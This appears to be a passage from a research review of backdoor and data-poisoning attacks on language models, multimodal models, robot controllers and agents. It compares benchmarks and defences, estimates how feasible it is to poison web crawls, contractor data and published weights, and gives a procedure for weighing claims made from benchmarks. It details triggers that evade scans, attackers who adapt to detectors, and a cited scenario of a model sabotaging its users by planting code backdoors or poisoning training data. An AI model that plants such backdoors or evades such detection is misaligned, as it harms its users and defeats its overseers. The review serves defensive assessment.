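Weight poisoning worked less well on larger models. Its attack success rate on two classification tasks was over 98% for GPT-2 but 57% to 71% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. Li and colleagues think that larger models have more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the right ones to edit. However, they kept the settings of the original attack, which was developed on GPT-2, and better settings might work on larger models.

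Attacks that hijack a model's reasoning showed the opposite trend. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that matched the attacker's target rose from 9% for the smallest Llama-2 to 39% for the largest, and reached 84% for the largest Llama-3. But the target was the correct answer multiplied by 2.1, so a model had to solve the problem before it could give the attacker's answer. Without an attack, these three models solved 21%, 50% and 89% of the problems. The smallest model already included the false multiplication step in more than 80% of its responses. Much of the trend therefore reflects differences in mathematical ability.

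### Seven defences on one model

Li and colleagues tested seven defences, all on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and only against data poisoning. One defence, which used GPT-4 to judge whether a prompt contained a trigger, did poorly on the refusal task. The table shows the average ASR with each of the other six.

| Defence | What it does | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful ones |
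|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 84% |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model on 100 clean examples | 38% | 84% |
| Pruning | Removes half of the weights | 27% | 86% |
| Temperature search | Changes how randomly the model picks tokens | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | Retrains the model to keep its activity consistent between layers | 5% | 86% |
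| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 0.1% | 42% |

Five of the six defences made practically no difference to the attack success rate for harmful requests, judging by the undefended rate of 84% in the main results. The published comparison instead gives an undefended rate of 96%, which makes every defence look at least somewhat useful. That figure is probably a copying error, because the five individual figures behind it are identical to those for mislabelling sentiment.

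The refusal backdoor is easier to remove because the model always gives much the same response, as in TrojAI's first language-model round, while harmful requests have many possible answers. CleanGen's 42% may understate how well it worked, since the backdoored models complied with about 33% of harmful requests even without a trigger.

A company that chose CROW for its refusal score would get no protection against the more dangerous backdoor. The attacks weren't designed to evade any of these defences, so even CleanGen's 0.1% result is only weak evidence of security.

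### Cheap fine-tuning, and more kinds of data

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 attacks on 18 datasets in more than 1,300 experiments. Seven of the attacks use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The other five change only the model's input, such as the worked examples in its prompt. Liu, Liang and colleagues left out pretraining attacks because they consider them idealised, given how little access an attacker would have. Yet the fine-tuning attacker in their benchmark can alter the model's parameters, and so has far more control than the outsider in Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiment.

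ELBA-Bench also measures the false trigger rate, which is how often a similar but wrong trigger activates the backdoor. In one test on Twitter posts, an attack with a multi-part trigger had an ASR of 100% and a false trigger rate of 99%. Another attack had an ASR of 88% and a false trigger rate of 9%. Ordinary users would be much more likely to set off the first attack by accident, which ASR alone doesn't show.

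The two language-model benchmarks report conflicting results for *BadNets*, the oldest attack. Both applied it to the same 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and the same collection of film reviews. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 100% in BackdoorLLM but 52% in ELBA-Bench, about what a clean model would score with two labels. On a dataset with 14 topics, ELBA-Bench reported 8%, close to the one in fourteen expected by chance, so the backdoor almost certainly failed there too. The reason for the conflict is unclear, but an attack's name and the model it targets are evidently not enough to predict whether it will work.

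*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 attacks and seven defences across images, text and audio. Its main experiments use a separate small classifier for each type of data and poison 10% of the training examples. This makes it closer to BackdoorBench than to a test of foundation models, but it does show what happens when a method is applied to another type of data.

The attacks transferred easily to other types of data, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% in every case, but the defences often failed to transfer. Anti-backdoor learning cut the ASR of *BadNets* on images from 95% to zero, but left it at 100% on text and left the Blended attack at 94% on audio. Two pruning defences rely on a type of layer that BERT, the text model, doesn't have. Ordinary fine-tuning was more dependable, though it still left an ASR of 18% to 50% on text.

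Yu and colleagues also gave a quarter of the examples random labels to imitate the mistakes in real datasets. The average accuracy of methods that detect poisoned examples rose from 63% to 68%, so clean benchmark data may slightly understate how well such methods work in practice.

### Pictures and text together, and robots

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture. It compares 12 attacks, which span five goals, on two 7-billion-parameter models. In the main tests, roughly 200 of some 20,000 fine-tuning examples, or about 1%, were poisoned.

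Text triggers worked nearly every time for four of the five goals. For the fifth, making the model mistake one object for another, they worked 18% to 78% of the time. A small patch on the picture, much like the original yellow square, made the models refuse a request at most 5% of the time. But with 5% of the data poisoned, the patch worked 99% of the time on the one model tested.

When BackdoorVLM trained a refusal backdoor with a text trigger and an image trigger together, the text alone activated it and the image alone did nothing. An assessment based on image patches would have missed the much easier route. BackdoorVLM has little support for testing defences, so it can't show whether the text triggers are also easier to remove.

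*AttackVLA* (2025) covers models that turn pictures and instructions into a robot's actions rather than into answers. It includes a backdoor that makes the robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. The researchers ran this attack in simulation and on physical robots.

A single success rate is a poor summary of such attacks because it counts each success equally, though the harm could be very different. *TMT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect robot backdoors during operation, illustrates three such attacks. One makes the robot move away from its task, another makes it pick up the wrong object, and the third makes it open its gripper partway through.

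### Agents judged by what they do

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive. It counts an attack as successful if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as deleting a database, buying the wrong item or stopping a car suddenly. It separately records whether the agent also completed the user's task.

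The benchmark groups attacks by whether they enter at the agent's planning, memory or tool-use stage. The table gives the average attack success rate for each model family.

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Claude | 10% | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini | 39% | 75% | 49% |
| Qwen | 35% | 55% | 54% |
| DeepSeek | 28% | 39% | 42% |

Memory attacks did best in four of the five families, probably because the agent keeps retrieving the poisoned material. The agents often completed the user's task about as well as they did before the attack, so a developer who checked only task scores could miss it.

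These averages leave out the web task, where results varied far more. No attack succeeded more than 9% of the time on the GPT model tested there, while most succeeded more than 85% of the time on the Gemini model. On the Claude model, one attack succeeded 97% of the time and the other five never worked.

The benchmark also defines backdoors broadly. Each attack tampers with one part of a working agent, such as the documents in its memory. This doesn't require changing the model's weights, so the benchmark can include commercial models and an open one with 671 billion parameters. Its results are useful for protecting an agent's memory and tools, but they don't show how easily someone could train a backdoor into a model of that size.

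Feng and colleagues also tested whether the signal CleanGen uses, the best defence in BackdoorLLM, works on agents. CleanGen checks for tokens to which the model gives suspicious probabilities. In agents, the tokens that served the attacker had only slightly higher probabilities than others, and the difference wasn't consistent. An agent may act on a trigger several steps later, after a lot of ordinary text, which weakens the signal.

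*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reuses two general agent-security benchmarks to test a backdoor over 3,868 runs. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) introduces a benchmark for attacks that an adversary plants in one step and activates later.

### Triggers that the benchmarks don't contain

Two attacks published later in 2026 use triggers that a search of the user's input would not find. In the first, the trigger is the hardware. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and software that run the model, and *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) trained models to respond to those differences. Given identical programming tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on the target hardware and 15.7% of the time on a supposed auditor's hardware. The rate before the final stage of the attack was 11.8%.

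An auditor who tested this model on only one type of chip could approve it however many prompts they tried. A benchmark that runs all its tests on one type of machine could miss the backdoor for the same reason. In an easier version of the attack, the model outputs a hidden marker. Two simple countermeasures, using more precise arithmetic or removing the least important tenth of the weights, each cut that version's success rate from 100% to below 1%. Loose and colleagues didn't test these countermeasures against an attacker who had prepared for them.

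In the second attack, the trigger is a rare sequence of a robot's own past movements. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on language models with 27 billion to 72 billion parameters, which had to steer simulated four-legged robots out of a room. When the researchers inserted the sequence into the robot's movement record, the robot failed to get out in all ten trials in almost every setting. Without the sequence, it usually got out in at least eight of ten trials, so the attack caused most of the failures but perhaps not all.

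The attacker here is the company that supplies the robot's controller. It hides the rule in the model's standing instructions, so a scan of the weights would not find it. The experiment doesn't show how often the sequence would occur on its own, because the researchers inserted it by hand.

More robot triggers appeared within weeks. *StepTrigger* (2026) uses readings from a legged robot's pressure and contact sensors as triggers, and *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses the position of a robot's joints. A benchmark with a fixed list of triggers soon becomes outdated, so any report of a good score should include a date and the triggers covered.

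### Which gaps have closed

| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | What counts as success | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorLLM | Fine-tuning, weights, internal activity or prompt | Mostly text | 70 billion parameters |
| ELBA-Bench | Fine-tuning or prompt | Labels, text and code | 33 billion among open models |
| BackdoorMBTI | Training of a small classifier | A wrong label | BERT |
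| BackdoorVLM | Fine-tuning | Text about a picture | 7 billion parameters |
| BackdoorAgent | Planning, memory or tools | Mostly actions | At least 671 billion parameters |

Benchmarks built for language models and agents have narrowed the gap most in the kinds of output they cover. Evaluators can now test whether a model writes harmful text or an agent takes a harmful action, which they couldn't do with classifier benchmarks.

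The gap in size has only partly closed, because the largest models appear mainly in tests that do not change their weights. Researchers who change the weights still tend to use small models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, partly because earlier studies used it. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses newer models, but none has more than 12 billion parameters.

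The evaluator still knows the triggers in advance, but they are more varied than before, and some recent work goes beyond fixed strings. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, the user's location, language or level of formality can trigger a backdoor.

The gap in training remains almost as wide as it was for image classifiers. BackdoorLLM's fine-tuning defence, which uses 100 clean examples, is the closest any of the five suites comes to post-training. None of the five could show the effect found in Hu and colleagues' agents, where clean post-training strengthened a backdoor.

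None of the suites redesigns its attacks to defeat the defence it is testing, either. Closing this gap would take less compute than closing the one in pretraining, because researchers could adapt an attack to CleanGen or CROW on a model with 7 billion parameters.

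## Could an attacker get poisoned data or a poisoned model into real use?

An attacker could probably get a small amount of poisoned text into a web crawl, and anyone can publish a poisoned model. It is much less certain that either would put a harmful backdoor into a widely used system. The evidence comes from researchers' measurements and demonstrations and includes no confirmed attack.

Backdoor benchmarks can't answer this question, because their software inserts the poison before the test begins. An assessor has to look separately at public web pages, at the examples that contractors and public repositories supply for post-training, and at finished weights that a company downloads. Poisoned web text has to survive crawling and filtering, and a contractor's poisoned examples have to get past reviewers. Poisoned weights are easy to publish, but the attacker still needs someone to choose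 to use them.

### Buying part of a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that an outsider could cheaply gain control of part of a large public dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so an attacker who buys an expired domain on such a list can change the pictures that users later download.

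In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets, and at least 0.79% in the most vulnerable one. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of the domains hosting their images had expired.

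The buyer controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks often need to poison only 0.01% of the data, but in the work they cite for that figure, the attacker could change both. The prices are also out of date, because six of the ten datasets added integrity checks after the researchers warned their maintainers. These checks compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original, so they also reject pictures that a website has merely resized or cropped.

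This attack doesn't work on a snapshot, a fixed copy of the content that everyone downloads, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will be taken can edit the content just beforehand. Wikipedia's snapshot process was predictable enough for an attacker to time an edit to the minute, and the poisoned text would then stay in the snapshot after editors had corrected the live page. A malicious edit made at a random time would rarely be in the official snapshot, because editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average.

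### Comments that survive the filters

Wikipedia is a tiny part of what language models train on. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining collection, while most of the rest comes from crawls of ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated whether an attacker could reach that larger part by posting comments on other people's pages. For a page chosen at random:

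P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, then ran them through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3. The last column of the table applies their percentages to a million pages.

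| Step | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall chance is about 0.13%. The filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through usually depends on the page around it. Pages with poisoned comments passed all the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for similar pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. Advertisements didn't work at all as a route, because crawlers don't extract their content.

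At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only 3.4% of those would have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, and cite the finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor.

That comparison makes the attack look easier than it is. The 250 documents were partly gibberish and far longer than the comments, which averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a further test, such rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

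An attack on an agent's commands looks far harder. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, and the backdoor nearly vanished in their test with 50,000. To get 500,000 pages through at the same rate, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages and post more than 12 million comments. The estimate doesn't cover attackers who publish their own pages instead.

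The estimate could be too high or too low. It is based on pages already in Common Crawl, so it leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits the page or visits before the comment appears. It also leaves out moderators and spam protection, because the researchers posted only on their own test sites to avoid harming anyone. But an attacker who chose pages carefully would do better than one who picked them at random. The estimate also uses the filters of one open dataset, and the leading laboratories may use different ones.

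Graf and colleagues also trained models on this kind of text. The poison favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and had no trigger, so this was a bias and not a backdoor. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the difference fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference of two or three points could be chance.

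An attacker would also struggle to poison 0.1% of tokens through comments. The earlier estimate of 0.13% is a share of pages, and it assumes that the attacker posts on every page that has comments. Each poisoned page would contain only a few dozen poisoned words, so the share of tokens would be much smaller. The lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, 0.001%, is probably closer to what an attacker could achieve. Poisoning at that rate moved the largest pretrained model by 11.2 points, but only 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning.

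Together, the results make it plausible that an outsider could get poison into pretraining data, but they don't show that the poison would do much harm in a finished assistant. Developers could also close this route by removing comments before training, one of the measures Graf and colleagues suggest.

### Contractors and shared training examples

An attacker needs far less material to poison post-training data. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, even in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. A contractor who wrote 1% of a set that size would supply 100 examples, so ordinary contract work could give an attacker enough access to plant a simple backdoor.

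More harmful behaviour may be harder to insert unnoticed. The backdoor that secretly uploaded a user's credentials took roughly 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples, and each had to show an agent running a command the user hadn't asked for. A reviewer who read even a small sample would have a good chance of noticing. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how closely the developer checks what its suppliers deliver.

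Microsoft security researchers treat this as a practical risk for coding agents. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer. Their warning supports the claim that such an attack is possible, but doesn't establish how often a poisoned dataset would get past a developer's checks. That rate is difficult to estimate from outside because companies usually keep their checks on contractors private. Graf and colleagues could run the filters for Dolma 3 themselves because its makers had published them.

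### Publishing a poisoned model

Making a poisoned model is cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the security company Semgrep, posted on X about altering a model with open weights. It took her about an hour and less than $100, according to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*. She first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept using even when told to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model also produced the flaw in response to new kinds of requests, and she found larger models easier to alter than small ones.

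Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger, and a model that regularly writes the same flaw is easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered. The account also gives no success rate, so the ten examples can't be compared with the counts from controlled experiments. The observation about larger models agrees with some of those experiments but not others, and one informal test adds little evidence.

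Another demonstration did use a trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that behaved normally until someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They then added potentially malicious code every time. One person made the models, each taking between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. Antipov also describes a model built by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin. When it worked on drug development, it secretly sent data out through an email tool.

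An attacker may not even need training examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can find such edits because the changed weights look abnormal. This kind of detection may not work on backdoors planted by ordinary training, because a large network can spread them over many small weight changes.

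These costs cover making the model but not getting anyone to use it. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that models poisoned by cheap fine-tuning are unlikely ever to reach production. Zhan and colleagues' results give this some support, since their largest coding model lost most of its ability when they inserted the backdoor. Later fine-tuning by the user can also weaken a backdoor. But AISLE's models showed no obvious fault in ordinary use, so the objection applies more to careless attackers than to careful ones. It also doesn't apply to a trusted developer that plants a backdoor before release, or to an intruder who replaces the files on that developer's page, because in either case the model already has users.

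Security specialists disagree about which protection is missing. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that no existing tool reliably detects tampering in a model, and that independent auditors and records of origin are urgently needed. A reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, agrees about records of origin but says that users need to be able to verify how a model was made and that nobody has altered it since, however hard its weights are to read.

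The reply is right about replaced files, because a fingerprint check would reveal them without anyone having to understand the weights. But the check can't show whether the original developer was honest. Someone would have to repeat the training or inspect the model to find that out, and repeating the pretraining of a large model is too expensive for most users.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

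So far, this section has described measurements, warnings and demonstrations, but no attacks on people who hadn't agreed to a test. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real-world poisoning of a web-scale dataset, and Graf and colleagues describe none in 2026. Paxton-Fear, Kaplan and AISLE built their poisoned models to demonstrate that the poison works.

Real attackers have tampered with the software around models. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents appeared in November 2026 on PyPI, a public library of Python software. They stole login credentials for cloud and software development services as soon as Python started. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) described an add-on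 that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent and had a backdoor, here meaning a hidden way to log in to the victim's computer. Neither case involved a model that had learned to respond to a trigger.

The same confusion affects figures for infected models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of the more than one million models (less than 0.04%) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malicious code hidden in a model file is different from a backdoor that the model has learned. The JFrog count shows that people upload harmful files and that users need to check what they download, but it doesn't measure how many models have learned backdoors.

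The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A backdoor is meant to stay hidden, and its effects could look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Poisoned text planted on the web today might also take months to reach a finished model. But attackers have a reason to prefer malicious software for now. A malicious package can steal credentials the moment it runs, while poisoned web text has to survive filtering and several stages of training before it has any effect. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who is willing to wait and wants to reach all of a model's users.

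## How should laboratories and governments weigh a claim based on a benchmark?

Laboratories and governments usually encounter a benchmark result as a slogan, a headline or a line in a model's documentation. These summaries tend to be broader than what the experiment showed. Before acting on one, they need to establish the narrower finding and ask what decision it can support.

### A procedure in six steps

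1. Name the kind of claim: possibility, trend, ranking, amount or assurance. Words such as "any", "removes" and "secure" often turn a modest finding into a universal one.
2. Compare the tested setting with the real one. The assessor lists the model, the data, the training stages, the trigger, the planted behaviour and the attacker's access, and asks whether each difference could plausibly change the result.
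3. Ask whether researchers measured the result at several model sizes while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. Even if they did, the assessor should write down how far the real model lies beyond the largest one tested.
4. Ask whether the attacker adapted to the defence. This matters most for claims that a defence works and hardly at all for claims that an attack is possible.
5. Check how the researchers counted success. They may have allowed one attempt or many, reported an average or a worst case, or ignored the damage to ordinary performance.
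6. Add evidence on access and consequence. Benchmark software inserts the poison itself and usually treats every success as equally harmful, so this evidence has to come from elsewhere.

When an answer is weak, assessors should narrow the claim rather than add the answers up into a score. An evaluation with five datasets, four model sizes and ten repeated runs still gives no assurance if the attacker never adapted.

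### "This defence removes backdoors"

Suppose a supplier claims that its defence removes backdoors because it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of several published attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 95% to 2%. Read literally, the claim covers every backdoor in every model, but the experiment showed only that the defence weakened those attacks on a small image classifier, at the settings the researchers chose.

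A defence that works on a small benchmark may need too much clean data to be practical for a foundation model. The pruning defence in BackdoorBench uses a trusted sample equal to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 pictures on CIFAR-10. For the largest model backdoored to produce gibberish, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, 5% would be 13 billion, and no team could read that much text to check it for triggers. A fixed number of clean examples might be enough however large the training set is, but a test on one dataset can't show that.

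The supplier's evidence also doesn't cover larger datasets. Neural attention distillation was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but ruined networks on ImageNet-1K, so a good score may not hold even on another image task. Unless the researchers redesigned their attacks to get around the defence, the 2% applies only to attackers who ignore it.

The 2% also needs a clean accuracy beside it. Abad and colleagues show how a summary figure can mislead without one. To see whether a defence behaves consistently across datasets, they calculated:

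Mean absolute difference score = average of |ASR on one dataset − mean ASR over all datasets|

A low score means that the ASR changes little from one dataset to another. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero. But the first two ruined the network on ImageNet-1K and PDB didn't finish on that dataset, so their low scores don't show that they worked.

The benchmark supports only a narrower version of the supplier's claim, that the defence weakened these attacks on CIFAR-10. That is enough for a laboratory to put the defence on a list of methods to try. The laboratory can then plant backdoors in a copy of its own model, apply the defence, and ask a team that knows the defence to evade it. Because the laboratory chose the triggers, it can measure the attack success rate before and after applying the defence.

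A government shouldn't accept the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that a repaired language model is clean. In TrojAI's language-model round, the repaired models with the best overall score still had an average attack success rate of 66%. Reese and colleagues warn more generally that defenders can't be certain a repair has removed the whole backdoor.

### "250 documents can backdoor any model"

The press has often shortened the result of Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that adding "a few hundred malicious documents" to training data can create backdoors, which is accurate as a claim about what is possible. The stronger version adds "any model" and omits what the backdoor does, so it combines a claim about the number of documents with a claim about all models.

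This claim does much better than the CIFAR-10 one on the question of size, because the researchers tested four sizes and repeated every run. It does worse on the comparison of settings, because the models only learned to produce gibberish, never went through post-training and received the poison without any filtering. The evidence therefore supports some versions of the claim and not others:

| Version of the claim | How well the evidence supports it |
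|---|---|
| An attacker doesn't need a fixed percentage of the training data | Well, for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| 250 documents can make a pretrained model produce gibberish after a trigger | Well, for the sizes and training recipe tested |
| 250 documents can make a finished agent run an attacker's command | Poorly: five runs with 250 documents produced no hits |
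| 250 documents can backdoor any model | Not at all, because nobody has tested most models, behaviours and recipes |

The first row matters most for policy. A regulator should reject a developer's argument that its training set is too large for an outsider to poison a meaningful share of it. Regulators also shouldn't treat 250 poisoned documents as a safety threshold.

Help Net Security also says that defending against poisoning takes far more work than carrying it out. The number of poisoned documents an attack needs doesn't establish this, because it leaves out the work of getting them past a developer's filters. The claim may be true for an attacker who publishes finished weights, but that attacker doesn't need to plant anything in a web crawl.

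Evidence on consequences comes from other experiments, and assessors have to be careful when they combine it with the document count. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes agents that leaked confidential information with over 80% success after an attacker poisoned as little as 2% of their data. Neither this experiment nor the one behind the document count tested whether 250 poisoned web pages could make an agent leak secrets at that rate.

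### "This open-weight model passed a backdoor scan"

A pass is evidence that a model is clean, but its strength depends on how often the scan would miss a backdoor. Let p be the chance of a backdoor before the scan, c the detector's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. Then:

Chance of a backdoor after a pass = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, for illustration, 1% of models of this kind have a backdoor, and the detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, and then lowers the catch rate to represent attackers learning to evade the scan.

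| | Attackers ignore the scan | Attackers partly evade it | Attackers fully evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Backdoored models that pass | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| Clean models that pass | 9,405 | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance that a model that passed has a backdoor | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 16% | 9% | 1% |

In the first column, a pass cuts the chance that the model is backdoored to about a nineteenth of its earlier value, and in the second only to about half. In the last column, the detector flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so a pass provides no evidence and the chance stays at 1%.

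The middle column also applies to a mixed population. If half of the 100 backdoored models come from attackers who ignore the scan and half from attackers who fully evade it, the overall catch rate is again 50%. But about 47 or 48 of the 50 models that the scan misses come from the attackers who evaded it. Scanning therefore removes mostly the work of careless attackers, and the attackers who remain are probably better at hiding the rest of the attack too.

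A buyer told that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models should ask what test produced that figure. Even if the detector catches every backdoored model in a test, the test needs at least 59 of them to rule out a true catch rate below 95% with the usual 95% confidence. This is because a detector with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all 59 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. TrojAI's first language-model round had 12 hidden models in all, which is far too few. Even a test with 59 backdoored models would support the 95% figure only for backdoors like those in the test.

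Running several detectors can help if they miss different backdoors. If two independent detectors each catch 50% of backdoored models, a backdoored model would pass both a quarter of the time, but the pair would wrongly flag nearly 10% of clean models instead of 5%. In practice, detectors built on the same idea tend to miss the same backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, though results on further held-out models varied.

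The 1% starting figure is even harder to justify than the catch rate. Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases of real poisoning: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, spammers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. None was an open-weight language model with a hidden trigger, so an assessor cannot take a usable rate from these cases. At best, an assessor can repeat the calculation with several starting figures, using a lower one for a verified file from a publisher with a good record than for an anonymous upload.

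But records of a model's origin can't replace the scan. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that signatures, fingerprints and similar records "do not independently establish behavioral safety". A developer can honestly document a model's origin without ever noticing that its training data was poisoned.

A failed scan needs follow-up too, since even in the table's best case five out of six flagged models are clean. It helps if the detector produces something a person can inspect. TrojAI's testers developed FEUD, which reconstructs an image trigger and then uses an image generator to make it more recognisable. In a competition with 16 backdoors in one image classifier, 100 survey participants tried to identify the reconstructed triggers from eight options. For FEUD's version of a clownfish patch, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did for an elephant-skin texture,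 which is worse than guessing. A recognisable trigger that reliably changes the model's behaviour is strong evidence of a backdoor, but an unrecognisable one doesn't show that the model is clean.

Whether a 0.5% chance is acceptable depends on how the model will be used. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a backdoor in an agent may affect its planning, tool use, commands, memory and outgoing data. A company might accept the risk for a model that drafts summaries for people to read, but refuse it for an agent with credentials for its servers. The certificate should also state which file the evaluator scanned, with which detectors and when, because later fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor and new attacks can invalidate an earlier pass.

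### What official and laboratory documents say

Official documents treat backdoors as a real danger but offer little measured evidence that anyone can find one in a foundation model. In NIST's March 2025 guide, which covers the subject in detail, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed most backdoor defences for convolutional image classifiers with fixed triggers. They add that newer triggers, which may depend on meaning or change with the input, would be difficult for methods that reconstruct a trigger or inspect the model.

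Their chapter on generative AI nevertheless refers readers to much the same defences, because it treats poisoning as reducible in largely the same ways for both kinds of system. It adds integrity checks on downloaded data and mentions research on finding backdoors by studying a model's internal workings. Guidance for foundation models therefore still rests partly on methods from small image classifiers.

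Vassilev and colleagues also complain that research on machine learning attacks in general lacks reliable benchmarks, which often makes it impossible to compare results from different papers. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it too. Their list of public benchmarks covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, general trustworthiness and the removal of unwanted knowledge. It includes none for backdoors, although BackdoorBench had existed since 2022 and BackdoorLLM since the previous August.

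The guide's most useful advice is to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and to limit the damage its outputs can do. This advice doesn't depend on a benchmark, because an agent that can't reach a company's credentials can't leak them, even if every scan missed the backdoor. The guide is voluntary and, by design, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on advanced AI for governments. None of the 17 entries in its table of technical safeguards is a backdoor scan. The table lists data curation as a way to keep a model from learning dangerous skills, and that entry doesn't mention planted triggers. The table also lists tools for interpreting and verifying models, which could in principle reveal a backdoor, but it warns that current methods rely on assumptions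 and rarely perform competitively in practice.

The same table rates adversarial training as an effective but imperfect way to make models resist misuse. An official would be wrong to apply that rating to backdoors, because in *Sleeper Agents* adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn policymakers that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

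Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) examines how the company's own model, Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable, might sabotage the organisations that use it. Two of the pathways it considers are inserting backdoors into code to help future misaligned models and poisoning those models' training data. A backdoor in code would be a flaw in ordinary software, while poisoned training data could produce a learned backdoor.

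Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding and for generating data, so its access was more like a contractor's than that of a stranger on the web. Estimates of how many web comments survive filtering don't apply to this threat. Experiments on poisoned post-training data and a laboratory's checks on the data its models write are more relevant.

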